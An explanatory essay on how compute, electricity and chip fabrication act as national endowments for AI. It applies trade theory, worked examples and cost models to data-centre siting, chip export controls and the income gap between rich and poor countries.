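# Compute, electricity and chip fabrication as sources of national advantage under AI

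## What factor endowments are, and which ones AI uses

A factor endowment is a country's stock of a productive input, such as labour, land, capital or energy. Economists use differences in endowments to explain part of what countries sell to each other. Countries with plenty of farmland and few people tend to export grain, and countries with many workers and little machinery tend to export clothing. Artificial intelligence (AI) relies on some unusual inputs, including compute, which is the capacity to do the calculations that train and run AI models. Specialised chips in data centres supply compute and need large amounts of electricity. Making advanced chips takes fabrication capacity, meaning the necessary factories, machines and know-how.

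### Comparative advantage, endowment and intensity

A country has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other products to make it than another country does. Suppose two imaginary countries both produce computing services and furniture. In a month, a worker in Northland can produce six units of computing or three of furniture, while a worker in Southland can produce one unit of computing or two of furniture. Northland's workers are better at both jobs. But Northland gives up two units of computing for each unit of furniture it makes, while Southland gives up only half a unit.

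Now suppose Northland moves one worker from furniture to computing and Southland moves three workers the other way. Northland gains six units of computing and loses three of furniture, while Southland loses three units of computing and gains six of furniture. Together they have three more units of each, and nobody works longer. If Northland then sells Southland four units of computing for four of furniture, Northland ends up with two more units of computing and one more of furniture than it started with. Southland ends up with one more unit of computing and two more of furniture.

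David Ricardo, who set out the principle in 1817, took the productivity gaps as given, while endowment theory offers a reason for them. Feenstra and Taylor's Macmillan textbook presents the standard version with two countries, two goods (shoes and computers) and two inputs (labour and capital). A country is labour-abundant if it has more labour per unit of capital than the other country. A product's factor intensity is how much of one input it needs relative to its other inputs. Shoes are labour-intensive if a shoe factory uses more workers per unit of capital than a computer factory does. In that case, the labour-abundant country exports shoes, a result economists call the Heckscher-Ohlin theorem.

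Both definitions rest on ratios, so a small country with a few big rivers can be electricity-abundant even if its neighbour generates a hundred times as much. Intensity can also shift with prices. The textbook's example is a New Balance shoe plant in Maine, where computerised equipment lets one person do the work of six, while Asian plants make similar shoes with individual sewing machines and many more workers. Operators of AI computing have some of the same flexibility. Expensive electricity gives them more reason to buy newer chips that do more calculation per unit of electricity, while cheap electricity keeps older chips worth running for longer.

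Two of the model's assumptions matter a good deal for AI. The first is that finished goods cross borders freely while inputs stay at home. The second is that endowments are given, although according to the textbook, immigration and investment can change them.

### One request, traced back to its inputs

When someone asks a chatbot to shorten a letter, the request goes to a model, which is a very large set of numbers fixed earlier by a process called training. Running the trained model to produce an answer is called inference. The model produces the answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and runs on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs).

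The chips use electricity to perform calculations, and Google has measured how much electricity a request takes. A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which electricity is used or supplied. A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt is a billion. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a thousand-watt appliance uses one kilowatt-hour in an hour. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text request to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. At that rate, one kilowatt-hour is enough for about 4,200 requests. The figure comes from Google's own staff, but it covers more than most outside estimates do. It includes the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that feed them, idle machines kept ready for jumps in traffic, and the building's cooling and power conversion. A narrower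 count, centred on the active chips, gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same request. Both figures exclude the energy used in training.

A short text answer is also among the least energy-intensive things an AI model produces. Video generation and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A thousand Gemini-sized requests use about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. The IEA puts the electricity use of all the world's data centres in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) and expects it to roughly double by 2030, to around 3% of world demand.

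The data centre is a hall of server racks with heavy cooling and electrical equipment. By 2027 one advanced rack, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Getting a grid connection is slow enough that developers now track the time to power, the wait from a project's approval until its chips have electricity and are running. Some in the United States are building gas generators on site instead, an arrangement known as behind-the-meter power. The IEA calculates that reliable supply of this kind takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's own demand. The electricity ultimately comes from a power station, on site or far away, that relies on a river, gas field, reactor or solar panels.

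Compute also depends on chip factories. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a fabrication plant, or fab, builds up the circuits on a disc of silicon. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the hundreds of steps of depositing, printing and etching this takes. Another plant usually cuts, tests and packages the result. The fab depends on equipment that very few firms can make, above all the machines that print the finest patterns with ultraviolet light.

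The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have fractional parts. Because chips differ so much in speed, the research group Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of one common model, Nvidia's H100, based on how many operations each can do per second. One of Google's recent chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The commercial unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip working for one hour.

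Measured by cost, AI computing is much more chip-intensive than electricity-intensive. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that this amounted to some 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. Running one for an hour therefore uses about 1.1 kilowatt-hours, which costs eleven cents at an illustrative price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour. By comparison, *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes customers in 2026 competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for a newer Nvidia chip on Amazon's cloud. That was a short-notice price in a shortage, and the newer chip is faster and draws more power than an H100, but these differences are far too small to close the gap. Electricity matters more as a limit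 on how many chips a country can run at all.

### Which inputs stay put

Electricity comes closest to fitting the textbook assumption that inputs don't move between countries. The IEA put cross-border electricity trade at 728 terawatt-hours in 2018, about 2.8% of world supply. The share was 9.1% in Europe, where grids are well connected, and 0.6% in Asia. These figures are old, but the physical reason for them remains. *Cost of Long-Distance Energy Transmission by Different Carriers* estimates that delivering a unit of energy over a long distance costs about eleven times as much by power line as by natural gas pipeline, and twenty to fifty times as much as by liquid-fuel pipeline.

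Some electricity endowments are more tied to place than others. A country with gas can burn it at home or export it where pipelines or tankers reach, so domestic users compete with foreign buyers. A country with a remote waterfall has to attract electricity users to the site. Aluminium smelters filled that role long before data centres, and AI can too because its output travels down a cable at almost no cost. Token export, the sale of AI output to foreign users from servers at home, is in effect a way to sell electricity that could not otherwise leave the country.

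River flow and gas reserves are endowments in the literal sense because they are part of a country's geography. The power stations, transmission lines and substations that turn them into usable supply are not endowments in this sense, and a country with plenty of gas or river flow can lack the equipment to use it. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA treats turbine supply as one of the chokepoints in energy technology. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others.

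Chips, by contrast, are light, valuable and sold worldwide, so a country with no chip industry can acquire a large stock in a couple of years if it has the money and the seller's government agrees. The stock then loses value quickly. The big cloud companies write off their AI hardware over roughly five or six years, but Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the analyst Brightman that its real economic life is about three. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), estimates one to three years, though its author invites correction. Brightman compares AI hardware with steel mills and railway track, which were written off over 40 to 45 years.

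Recent rental prices are evidence against the shortest of these estimates. SemiAnalysis found that demand for H100s was still high in 2026, because they offer the best performance for the money in some training work, and that the price of one-year rental contracts for them had risen 40% from its low in October 2025. A chip's useful life evidently depends on how scarce newer chips are. Old chips remain profitable in a shortage, but a glut could lead owners to retire them early. Even six years is short for a national asset. If a country stopped receiving chips, its stock would lose about a sixth of its original value each year on the cloud companies' accounting and about a third on Brightman's. A country therefore has to keep buying chips to maintain its compute, so a seller can harm it by refusing new shipments, without touching the chips already delivered.

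Fabrication capacity lasts longer and is much harder to acquire. According to IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes an estimated 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the extreme-ultraviolet printing machines they require. Both firms date from the 1980s. A government can pay for a building and, if export rules allow, for most of the machines. The experience needed to keep defects rare over hundreds of steps takes longer to acquire. Chip designs also can't simply be moved to a rival's plant, because engineers draw up each one for a particular manufacturing process.

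The same IAPS essay compares compute to oil and steel-making capacity in earlier periods because all are scarce, concentrated, useful to both economies and armies, and possible to withhold from a rival, as the United States did when it embargoed oil to Japan in 1941. The oil comparison works well for denial but less well for the source of the advantage, since oil is a natural deposit that does not deteriorate in the ground, while chips have to be bought and lose value even when unused. Steel capacity is the better parallel for both chips and fabs. They are endowments only in the sense of accumulated stocks, which subsidies, purchases, alliances and embargoes can enlarge or shrink within a few years for chips and over decades for fabs.

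### Hosting, owning and the power to cut off

People often conflate three separate facts when they say a country "has" a certain amount of compute. A country hosts compute if the chips are on its soil, and owns it if it has the legal claim to the chips and the income they earn. The third fact is whether it has the power to cut the compute off, which may belong to neither the host nor the owner.

An American cloud company can own chips in a Norwegian data centre and rent them to an AI developer whose users live in Brazil. The cloud company receives the rental income. Norway sells the electricity, collects whatever taxes apply, and can regulate the site or disconnect it. The developer owns almost nothing in the building. This arrangement is normal; OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all of the compute they use. Epoch AI's ownership figures count these chips as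 the cloud company's and do not show which country they are in.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States to compare where the projects are located with the nationality of their operators, meaning whoever runs the site or sells its cloud service. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value. Confirmed domestic operators accounted for only 11% of the value. These figures are rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, investment is used as a proxy for computing capacity, and Chinese projects are probably undercounted. No operator was identified for 36% of the value, so the true American share could be well above 48%. The operator's nationality matters because international law allows a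 state to claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over whatever happens on its territory, so two governments may give the same data centre conflicting orders.

The chip supplier's government also has leverage. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues found chip information used American-designed GPUs. American export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, which reports that case, surveys products that American firms sell to governments worried about this dependence, including Nvidia-backed computing sites in 25 countries. It concludes that these products often change the form of the dependence without removing it. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers hold their own encryption keys, which protects the data from Microsoft but doesn't guarantee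 that the service will continue. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that such an order could apply to them.

### The kinds of evidence

Trade models show how wages, prices and exports would change once AI enters as an input, but their results are only as reliable as their assumptions. Cost models estimate where computing would be cheapest to run, while siting data record where companies actually built, and the differences between the two are also informative. National electricity statistics show how much power a country can generate, though a national surplus may not reach a given site. Estimates of chip production help show who could supply whom. Trade in aluminium and other electricity-intensive goods provides a longer record, covering decades in which cheap power either attracted industry or failed to. Export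 controls come nearest to an experiment in withholding an input, but nobody can observe what China would have done without them. The few, recent cases of bargaining and war can establish that a form of leverage exists, but not how often it works.

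## What trade theory predicts when AI becomes an input

The Heckscher-Ohlin theorem predicts that countries export what makes intensive use of their abundant inputs, so electricity-rich countries should export AI services if these need a lot of electricity relative to labour. The theorem doesn't cover how much countries earn from those exports, which depends on who owns the AI and how much competition the owners face. Economists using fairly similar models reach different conclusions about how much poor countries would earn.

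### A worked example

The Macmillan version assumes fixed endowments and free trade in finished goods. It also assumes that inputs can move between industries within a country, that both countries have the same technology, and that consumers everywhere have the same tastes whatever their income. It rules out reversals of factor intensity, such as farming being capital-intensive in the United States but labour-intensive in many poor countries, so the theorem gives no clear prediction about farming. Feenstra and Taylor accept that identical technology and tastes are unrealistic, but assume them to isolate the effect of endowments.

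Two imaginary countries, Riverland and Plainland, have 100 workers each. Riverland has 260 units of electricity and Plainland has 140. A unit of AI services takes one worker and three units of electricity, while a piece of furniture takes one worker and one unit. Each country has only one combination of outputs that keeps every worker busy and uses all its electricity.

| | Riverland | Plainland |
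|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 |
| Electricity | 260 | 140 |
| AI services produced | 80 | 20 |
| Furniture produced | 20 | 80 |
| AI services consumed after trade | 60 | 40 |
| Furniture consumed after trade | 60 | 40 |

Suppose households in both countries spend two-thirds of their income on AI services, an unrealistically high share that keeps the numbers round. Without trade, a unit of AI services would cost one piece of furniture in Riverland, which has more electricity than its workers can use, and three in Plainland, where electricity is the bottleneck. With trade, the price settles at two. Riverland sells 20 units of AI services for 40 pieces of furniture, and both countries are better off than without trade.

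At that price a unit of electricity earns the same in both countries, and so does a worker, which economists call factor price equalisation. Trade in AI services has evened out electricity prices without a power line between the countries. According to *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026), the main limit on sending requests to distant data centres is latency, the delay before the answer arrives, though legal restrictions and the capacity of the receiving site also matter.

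### When one endowment grows

Countries are adding power stations and chips quickly, so changes in their endowments matter as much as the starting point. Under the Rybczynski theorem, when a country's stock of one input grows, output of the good that uses it intensively rises and output of the other good falls (LibreTexts, *The Rybczynski Theorem*).

More electricity can, surprisingly, shrink an industry that uses it. Suppose Plainland builds power stations and gains 20 units of electricity. It has no spare workers, so ten people move from furniture to AI services. Furniture output drops by ten pieces, which frees another ten units of electricity. The combined 30 units are exactly enough for ten more units of AI services. Electricity supply has grown by 14% and AI output by 50%, while furniture output has fallen by an eighth, although nothing went wrong in that industry.

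Data centres employ few people, so their growth probably won't draw much labour from other industries, but it can draw electricity from them. If a country imports chips faster than it builds power stations, its AI output grows, and its aluminium or fertiliser output may have to shrink to free the power.

The economist Lundahl states the theorem on the condition that goods prices stay constant, which is reasonable for a small country but doubtful for China or the United States. In the example, Plainland's expansion raises world output of AI services from 100 units to 110 and cuts furniture from 100 to 90. If spending habits stay the same, the price of a unit of AI services falls from two pieces of furniture to about 1.6. Riverland has changed nothing, but it now gets slightly more AI services and a sixth less furniture. An electricity-rich exporter can therefore lose when another country catches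 up, even if it keeps all its customers.

### A poor record in tests

Economists have tested the theory for seventy years, and in its simple form it has mostly failed. Wassily Leontief ran the first famous test in 1953, using a table of American industries' purchases from one another in 1947. Economists assumed that the United States was rich in capital and would export capital-intensive goods. Leontief found that producing American exports used $13,700 of capital per worker, while producing the goods that competed with imports used $18,200, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.581 International Trade* (2013). This result became known as the Leontief paradox.

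Edward Leamer showed in 1980 that Leontief had run the wrong test. If trade is unbalanced, or if there are more than two inputs, a capital-rich country can be a net exporter of both capital and labour, as the United States was in 1947. The test should compare capital per worker in what a country produces with capital per worker in what it consumes. When Leamer made this comparison with Leontief's data, the paradox disappeared, as *Empirical Tests of the Factor Abundance Theory* recounts.

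Later tests used a more general version of the theorem, named after Jaroslav Vanek, which gives an exact number for each country and input. A country's net exports of an input, counting the amounts used to make the goods it trades, should equal its own stock minus the world's stock multiplied by its share of world spending. Riverland accounts for 60% of world spending, and 60% of the world's 400 units of electricity is 240. It has 260 units, so its net exports should be 20. Its AI exports took 60 units to make and its furniture imports took 40, which gives the predicted 20.

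The formula predicts actual trade poorly. In 1987, Bowen, Leamer and Sveikauskas tested it on 12 inputs in 27 countries and found that it correctly predicted whether a country was a net exporter or importer of an input only 61% of the time. It predicted which of two inputs a country exported more of 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Trefler (1995), in *The Case of the Missing Trade and Other Mysteries*, found two patterns in the failures: countries trade far less than their endowments imply, and poor countries appear to be abundant in nearly every input, which makes no sense if countries export their abundant inputs. MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces one measure of the missing trade, in which the variation in actual trade in inputs was about 3% of the variation the theory predicted.

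The theory fits the data much better once economists drop its least realistic assumptions. In *An Account of Global Factor Trade*, Davis and Weinstein (2001) allowed for differences in technology and input prices, goods that are not traded internationally, and trade costs. They found that ten rich countries and a rest-of-world group exported their abundant inputs in roughly the amounts the theory predicts. *Endowments, Skill-Biased Technology, and Factor Prices* reports a compatible result for skilled and unskilled labour in 38 countries, where endowments mattered alongside differences in how much of each input a dollar of output required.

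Endowments shape trade, but raw quantities predict it poorly. Ranking future AI exporters by electricity per head would be the kind of prediction that failed in 1987. Because newer chips do more with each kilowatt-hour, the ranking would at least need to account for how much computing each country can get from its electricity.

### Cowen's prediction, and chips that move

The economist Tyler Cowen made the endowment argument about AI in a 2023 Bloomberg column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *How will AI remake the rules of international trade?*. He argued that countries where energy is expensive, or where climate policy or regulation limits its use, would import AI services from energy-rich ones. His possible exporters were Spain and Morocco with solar power, South Korea with nuclear power, and whichever countries pioneer fusion. He expected the United States to still export a lot through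 companies such as OpenAI and Google, but thought its trouble building affordable infrastructure would send many of the gains abroad.

Cowen's point about expensive energy looks weak. Halving the price of electricity would save less than 1% of the $14 per GPU-hour that some customers were offering in the 2026 shortage, and the saving would still be below 10% if rental prices fell by nine-tenths. The point about countries that do not let their energy use grow holds up better, because a site that can't get a grid connection can't run the chips at any price. On this reading, South Korea or Morocco would attract data centres far more by having power available soon than by charging a few cents less for it.

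Chips are traded across borders, whereas the theorem assumes that a country's endowments are not. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) estimates that these products made up 23% of American goods imports in 2025. Imports of them had grown by 73% since 2023, while other goods imports had grown by 3%. Mexico and Taiwan together accounted for about half of American trade in these products. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, therefore imports a large part of its AI endowment.

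It would be natural to conclude that mobile chips sink the endowment view, but I think that gets the logic backwards.

If every country can buy chips at the same world price, chips give no country an advantage, and advantage comes instead from inputs that can't move, including power, land and permits. Electricity endowments therefore matter more under free trade in chips than when chips are rationed, since a country with idle power stations and no chips has no AI services to sell.

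### Scale and skill

Endowment theory usually assumes constant returns to scale, so that a firm or industry twice as big is no more efficient. Goldfarb and Trefler (2017), in *AI and International Trade*, doubted that this fits AI. Prediction accuracy improves with more data, though at a diminishing rate, growing roughly with the square root of the number of observations. They found that extra data matters more for rare cases. Microsoft's search engine had billions of searches to learn from but might receive an unusual query only two or three times. Google received it more often and answered it better, which brought in more users and more data.

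They also set out a simple model of industry-wide economies of scale. A firm's output is Q^a × F(L, K), where L and K are its labour and capital, F has constant returns to scale, Q is the output of the entire industry, and a is between zero and one. If Q means world output, every country benefits equally and scale has no effect on who exports. If Q means national output, the country with the bigger industry is more productive and captures the whole world market. With a at 0.1, a national industry ten times as large as its rival would be about 26% more productive, which would outweigh most plausible savings on electricity.

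Goldfarb and Trefler could not tell whether AI knowledge stays within a country or spreads abroad. Published research and reverse engineering carry knowledge across borders, and a study of memory chips in the 1980s had found that the benefits of scale were entirely international. But AI researchers cluster in a few cities, and DeepMind opened its first office outside Britain in Edmonton because a leading researcher, Richard Sutton, lived there. If knowledge spreads abroad quickly, a government that subsidizes it helps other countries as well and gains no national advantage.

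In Goldfarb and Trefler's simplest model, the scarce endowment is scientists, and the country with more of them exports more search-engine services. Some evidence supports treating skill as an endowment. *Comparative Advantage in AI-Intensive Industries*, by Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, studied American imports from 68 countries between 1999 and 2019 and found that the number of science and engineering graduates was among the factors behind exports in AI-intensive industries. But it measured AI intensity by how many jobs in an industry required machine-learning and data skills, so its results have little bearing on electricity or chips. In 2017, Goldfarb and Trefler could treat staff as the main cost of building AI capability and hardware as something to rent, but that is hard to reconcile with the amount of computing OpenAI now uses.

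Barriers to trade can also override endowments. *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade* (Sun and Trefler, 2023) estimates that using AI raised the number of foreign users of a mobile app more than tenfold on average. The effect was half as large for users in countries with strong restrictions on cross-border data flows.

### Wages converge while incomes diverge

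A simple model from 2026 applies Heckscher-Ohlin trade theory to AI's effect on the income gap between rich and poor countries. It has two regions, North and South, and two inputs, skilled and unskilled labour. Trade equalises the price of each input, so each type of worker earns the same wage in both regions. The North is richer only because a larger share of its workers are skilled, and skilled workers earn more.

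AI then enters as a perfect substitute for skilled workers, and its supply grows without limit. Skilled work becomes abundant everywhere, so the skilled wage falls. Unskilled wages rise because unskilled work is now the scarce complement. Suppose that 60% of Northern workers and 20% of Southern workers are skilled, and that skilled workers earn three times as much as unskilled ones. The average Northern wage is then 57% above the Southern one. The gap shrinks to 18% if the skilled wage falls to one and a half times the unskilled wage, and it disappears if the two wages are equal.

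Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) found that something similar could happen within a country. In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, they used household data and a model of which tasks AI takes over, and concluded that AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing high earners.

Wages are only part of income, though. The money that once paid skilled workers now goes to the owners of the models, energy and data centres that replaced them. Much of it is rent, the income an owner earns from an input's scarcity, above what is needed to keep the input in use. Under the model's assumptions, the North owns 80% of these rents and the South 20%. Wages plus AI rents per head then diverge between the two regions, even as wages converge.

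The effect is so large because most people live in the South. If the South has about 80% of the world's people and the North receives 80% of AI rents, each Northerner receives 16 times as much as each Southerner. The South would have to own around two-thirds of the world's AI rents to keep AI from widening the income gap. Each Northerner would still receive about twice as much rent as each Southerner, but the convergence in wages would offset the difference. The paper puts the South's present share of AI capital in the low single digits.

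The 80% and two-thirds figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The paper says that the exact threshold depends on the model's settings, and that the South probably still grows richer in absolute terms. It also notes that differences in skill account for only about half of the income gap between countries. If AI makes skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, wages diverge too. Because the model is static, it leaves out investment and the usual route by which poor countries have moved into more complex industries.

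*The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* uses a growth model in which poor countries adopt AI some years after rich ones. In its central scenario, the delay eventually leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been without it. The important variable in this model is how soon a country puts AI to productive use, which it could do with rented compute.

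### Exporters of labour and raw materials

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, are more pessimistic about wages in poor countries, mainly because they expect AI to replace different inputs. They worry that it will reduce the need for unskilled labour and natural resources, which many poor countries sell.

In their resource model, world output is Y = L^γ × N^(1−γ), where L is skilled labour in rich countries and N is the resources that a poor country exports. In competitive markets the exporter receives a share 1−γ of world income. An innovation that lets producers use skilled labour in place of some resources raises γ. World output grows, which helps the exporter, but its share shrinks. For a small rise in γ, the exporter's income changes in proportion to (1−γ) × ln(L/N) − 1, so it gains only if resources are extremely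 scarce. If resources start with half of world income, for example, producers will adopt the innovation whenever N/L is below 1, but the exporter benefits only if N/L is below about 0.14. Anywhere in between, the world gets richer and the exporter gets poorer. (These thresholds depend on the units of measurement, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates.)

The same algebra applies when capital replaces unskilled labour. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a country that exports textiles to pay for food. A government can tax the winners from new technology to compensate the losers if both live in its territory, but no institution can do this on a large scale between countries.

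The disagreement with the wage-convergence model is mostly about which workers AI replaces. If AI continues to advance faster in office work than in physical work, skilled wages should come under pressure first. Capable robots would make Korinek and Stiglitz's case more relevant. They also find that, over longer periods, higher returns lead people to accumulate more capital, which can raise wages again. But if production also needs a scarce natural resource, the owners of that resource may take the gains. In the extreme case where machines are perfect substitutes for workers, these owners receive all the long-run gains from higher productivity.

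If AI makes energy the scarce resource, countries with large rivers or gas fields would benefit. In 2021 Korinek and Stiglitz thought it more likely that AI would reduce overall demand for energy, despite the needs of data centres. Even with the IEA's forecast growth, data centres would use a small enough share of the world's electricity that savings elsewhere could outweigh their demand. A country with spare hydropower could easily gain from AI while an oil exporter loses.

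### Which input earns the rent

The 80/20 model puts the owners of models, energy and data centres into one group, but how the returns are divided among them is crucial for a country whose main endowment is electricity. The paper presenting the model casts doubt on hosting foreign-owned data centres, because the host's payments for leases and electricity stay largely the same however valuable the AI becomes, while the owners of the chips and models keep the higher margins. In 2023, Cowen wrote that it remained to be seen whether models or the computing behind them would be more profitable.

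Competition could remove much of the rent. If many firms could supply unlimited artificial skilled labour, its price would fall to roughly the cost of running it, and the surplus would go to users everywhere, including those in poor countries that own no AI. Econlib describes a related 2025 model by the economist Restrepo, in which wages converge to the cost of the compute needed to replicate a worker's skills. In that model, cheap compute benefits buyers of skilled work by lowering the wages of the people who sell it.

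Goldfarb and Trefler's analysis of profits suggests why competition might not eliminate them. When firms can enter a market freely, they do so until the extra profits are gone. But economies of scale keep new firms out, so a few large firms can stay very profitable, and a government can gain by helping a domestic firm become one of them. Their example is Airbus, which European governments subsidised heavily in a market with room for only two makers of large jets. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, model the same tension among workers, with AI narrowing differences in individual performance while value moves to concentrated assets that complement AI.

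Even with strong competition among AI developers, users would not receive all the gains from AI if some input remained scarce. While chips are scarce, their makers and owners can charge more, as the $14 GPU-hour suggests. If chip supply outgrew the supply of sites with power, the owners of those sites could charge more instead, and an electricity-rich host country could take part of the gain through taxes or higher power prices. Trade theory can't predict which shortage will last longer, because that depends on how fast companies and governments build fabs and power stations.

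The theory also cannot determine the price when there are very few buyers and sellers. In the Riverland and Plainland example, competition set the price of AI services at two pieces of furniture. With a single seller and a single buyer, any price between one and three pieces could have left both countries better off than without trade, and the outcome would have depended on which country could more easily do without the deal.

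## Cost models of where AI computing is cheapest to run

In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modeled trade in compute across 85 countries for the World Bank and found that cheap electricity rarely makes a country a competitive exporter. Researchers who also priced the wait for a grid connection found that getting power early is worth a lot, even when the power is expensive.

### What goes into a GPU-hour

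Lokshin asked whether energy-rich developing countries could sell computation abroad instead of raw energy. In the model, the cost of a unit of compute covers hardware, electricity and the data centre itself. Hardware makes up about 90% of that cost and is priced roughly the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% across countries. If a GPU-hour costs $2 and $1.80 of that is hardware, a country with free electricity and buildings would save only 20 cents.

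Computing looks cheaper in some countries than it is because the state sells electricity below cost. If such a country exported compute, the subsidy would also benefit foreign buyers. Lokshin corrected for this by using electricity prices that cover the full cost of supply, and several developing countries still ranked among the cheapest producers.

Suppose a chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overheads. An hour of electricity for it costs 6 cents at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and 15 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the country with cheaper power saves 9 cents per GPU-hour. Now suppose that operators in that country have a higher cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. Lokshin estimates that a gap of ten percentage points adds about 29 cents per GPU-hour, which is more than three times the electricity saving in this example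 and roughly four times the spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers in the model. A financing gap of just over three points would cancel the 9 cents.

The 29 cents is plausible. If a chip and its share of the server and building tie up $25,000, an extra ten percentage points costs $2,500 a year, or about 29 cents for each of the year's 8,760 hours.

The financing gap depends on both where the data centre is and who builds it. Lokshin compares large cloud companies from rich countries with locally financed operators in developing ones. If one of those cloud companies builds the site in a developing country with its own money, much of the gap could disappear, although investors may still want extra return for the country's risks. But the foreign company would then own the chips, so a poor country with cheap power may have to accept an uncompetitive cost if it wants to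 own the compute it hosts.

Idle chips can raise the cost of computing more than expensive capital does. Hardware that costs $1.80 per hour of useful work when always busy costs $2.57 when busy 70% of the time. In a Saudi study, Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues found that most of the savings came from moving from partial to steady use, with smaller savings once a data centre was already busy. A country with cheap power and few customers nearby therefore needs foreign demand from the start.

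### Why low costs may not lead to exports

Lokshin's model includes two obstacles between a cheap producer and a foreign customer. One is latency, which acts as an "iceberg cost" in economists' terms, as if part of a cargo melted on the way. If delay removes 5% of a service's value, the supplier has to provide a little more than 105 units for the customer to get the benefit of 100. In the model, latency affects inference but not training, so a developer could train anywhere.

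The other obstacle is a sovereignty premium, the extra cost a buyer attaches to compute in a country it doesn't trust. The premium depends on the pair of countries, so a German bank and a Kazakh bank could attach very different premiums to the same Kyrgyz data centre. If computing costs $1 at home and 85 cents abroad, a 20% premium raises the effective foreign price to $1.02, and the buyer stays at home.

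With these premiums included, developing countries lose nearly all of their potential exports to the mostly rich members of the OECD. Lokshin thinks this helps explain why Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest potential producer in the model, has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most data-centre investment among developing countries, yet they rank in the middle on cost.

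I find the logic of the sovereignty premium more convincing than its size.

The data behind the calibration are rough in places. *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) lists measures of the rule of law, construction costs, electricity prices and network delays, among others, but no dataset on how much more buyers pay for compute in a country they trust. The grid-reliability index relies partly on scores that Lokshin assigned from general knowledge, and the electricity prices for about twenty countries come from a manual search. The conclusion holds even if these inputs contain a good deal of error, however, because a premium of 20% or more cancels out a cost advantage of 12% to 20%.

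*The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of cloud services in general. It describes them as a new kind of factor-endowment trade in which institutional quality, policy choices and risk matter alongside the classical inputs.

### What a year's delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, estimates how much the same data centre would be worth to its owner in ten countries. The hypothetical site uses 100 megawatts, which is large but well below what the biggest training sites use. A large technology company pays for it out of its own profits, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips and replaces them every four years.

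The model totals 12 years of revenues and costs, including taxes, and adds the site's value at the end of that period, which it sets at eight times average yearly operating earnings. It discounts future money at 6% a year after inflation, so $106 next year counts the same as $100 today. The results are an average of two cases, one in which the company waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs gas generators on site until the connection arrives.

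Revenue is the most uncertain part. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a GB200 chip initially rents for $10 an hour, that the price falls as newer chips come out, and that chips are in use for 70% of the available hours. They also assume the same revenue in every country. On these assumptions, a site in the United States is worth about $10 billion, and they calculate how much various changes would reduce that value.

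| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million |

A year's delay costs only $543 million, even though the site would bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, because in the model the delay postpones the revenue but doesn't cancel it, and it postpones the purchase of the chips too. At a 6% discount rate, an asset worth $10 billion today is worth about $9.4 billion if everything happens a year later, so discounting alone accounts for roughly the whole loss.

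The cost of delay therefore depends on how profitable the data centre is. If the site were worth half as much, a year's delay would cost about half as much, while doubling the electricity price would still cost around $441 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If the same ratio holds for larger falls in revenue, a fall of only about an eighth would make doubled electricity prices as costly as a year's delay. They likewise say that power costs matter more when margins are thin, and that fast access to power matters more when profits are high.

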